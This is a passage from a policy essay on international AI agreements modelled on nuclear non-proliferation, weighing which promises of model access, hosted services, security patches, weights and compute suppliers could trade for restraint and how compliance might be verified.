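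The benefits lose value just as quickly. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, a model that a supplier promises at the start of a two-year negotiation will be obsolete by the end. An AI agreement would have to promise continuing access to models of a certain standard, and someone would have to update that standard every few months. This would help the supplier, because a country that expects newer models has a reason to keep to the agreement.

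Exchanging access for restraint is harder when a competitor offers access without conditions. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying access sends customers to Chinese suppliers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The OpenRouter figures show that many people will switch, but they are weak evidence about hospitals or ministries because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers choosing for themselves.

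The nuclear suppliers had rivals too, but the United States and the Soviet Union still wrote the NPT together during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might similarly want to keep tools for making pathogens or breaking into power grids away from criminals. They are much less likely to agree on limiting ordinary models, which each wants the rest of the world to use. A narrow agreement on hazardous capabilities therefore seems more realistic than a general one on access.

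### Which promises could suppliers keep?

Ordinary hosted services are the easiest to deliver. A company could provide translation, tutoring or medical advice to a whole country and still filter dangerous requests. The recipient would mainly worry about losing the service, so a contract should guarantee it for several years, require long notice before withdrawal and let the recipient move its data to another supplier. An emergency clause could allow the company to suspend one dangerous function without shutting down the rest.

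But it would be wrong to make basic services depend on a government's good behaviour. A patient who has a claim to a diagnosis doesn't lose that claim because a minister hid a data centre. Sanctions usually make exceptions for medicine for this reason. Suppliers could reward restraint with extra computing power or early access to new models, and provide the services people need for their health or schooling regardless.

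The same applies to defensive tools. If suppliers withheld a patch from a country that broke its promises, flaws in its hospital software could endanger patients, and intruders could hijack its computers to attack other countries. Suppliers should distribute patches freely and offer stronger scanning tools through vetted national teams. They could still ask countries to report AI-enabled attacks quickly and share samples of the code, which would help defenders elsewhere as Indonesia's virus samples helped vaccine makers. Poor countries can do this even if they have no AI industry, and they would have good reason to ask for a contract before sending the samples.

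Model weights are poorly suited to being exchanged for a promise of restraint, because the supplier can't take them back if a country breaks its promise. North Korea had to operate a reactor to get its plutonium, but a country that has the weights needs no comparable step. A developer should therefore give away only models that would be safe even with a recipient who had promised nothing, which makes a bargain unnecessary.

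Compute suits an exchange best. Suppliers can count it, recipients want more of it every year, and a supplier can end a rental if the recipient breaks the terms. For example, several African countries might share a data centre with guaranteed capacity and in return report large training runs and admit inspectors. If they bought the chips outright, the supplier could punish a violation only by refusing to sell replacements.

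The agreement would have to specify who decides whether a country has broken its terms. A panel that included recipients would be more credible than an exporter acting alone, though it would need to act quickly. The United States and China would also have to report their own largest training runs and accept some inspection. They would resist, since inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. But if they exempted themselves, they would be asking other countries to accept limits that they did not accept themselves, as the nuclear powers have done for half a century.
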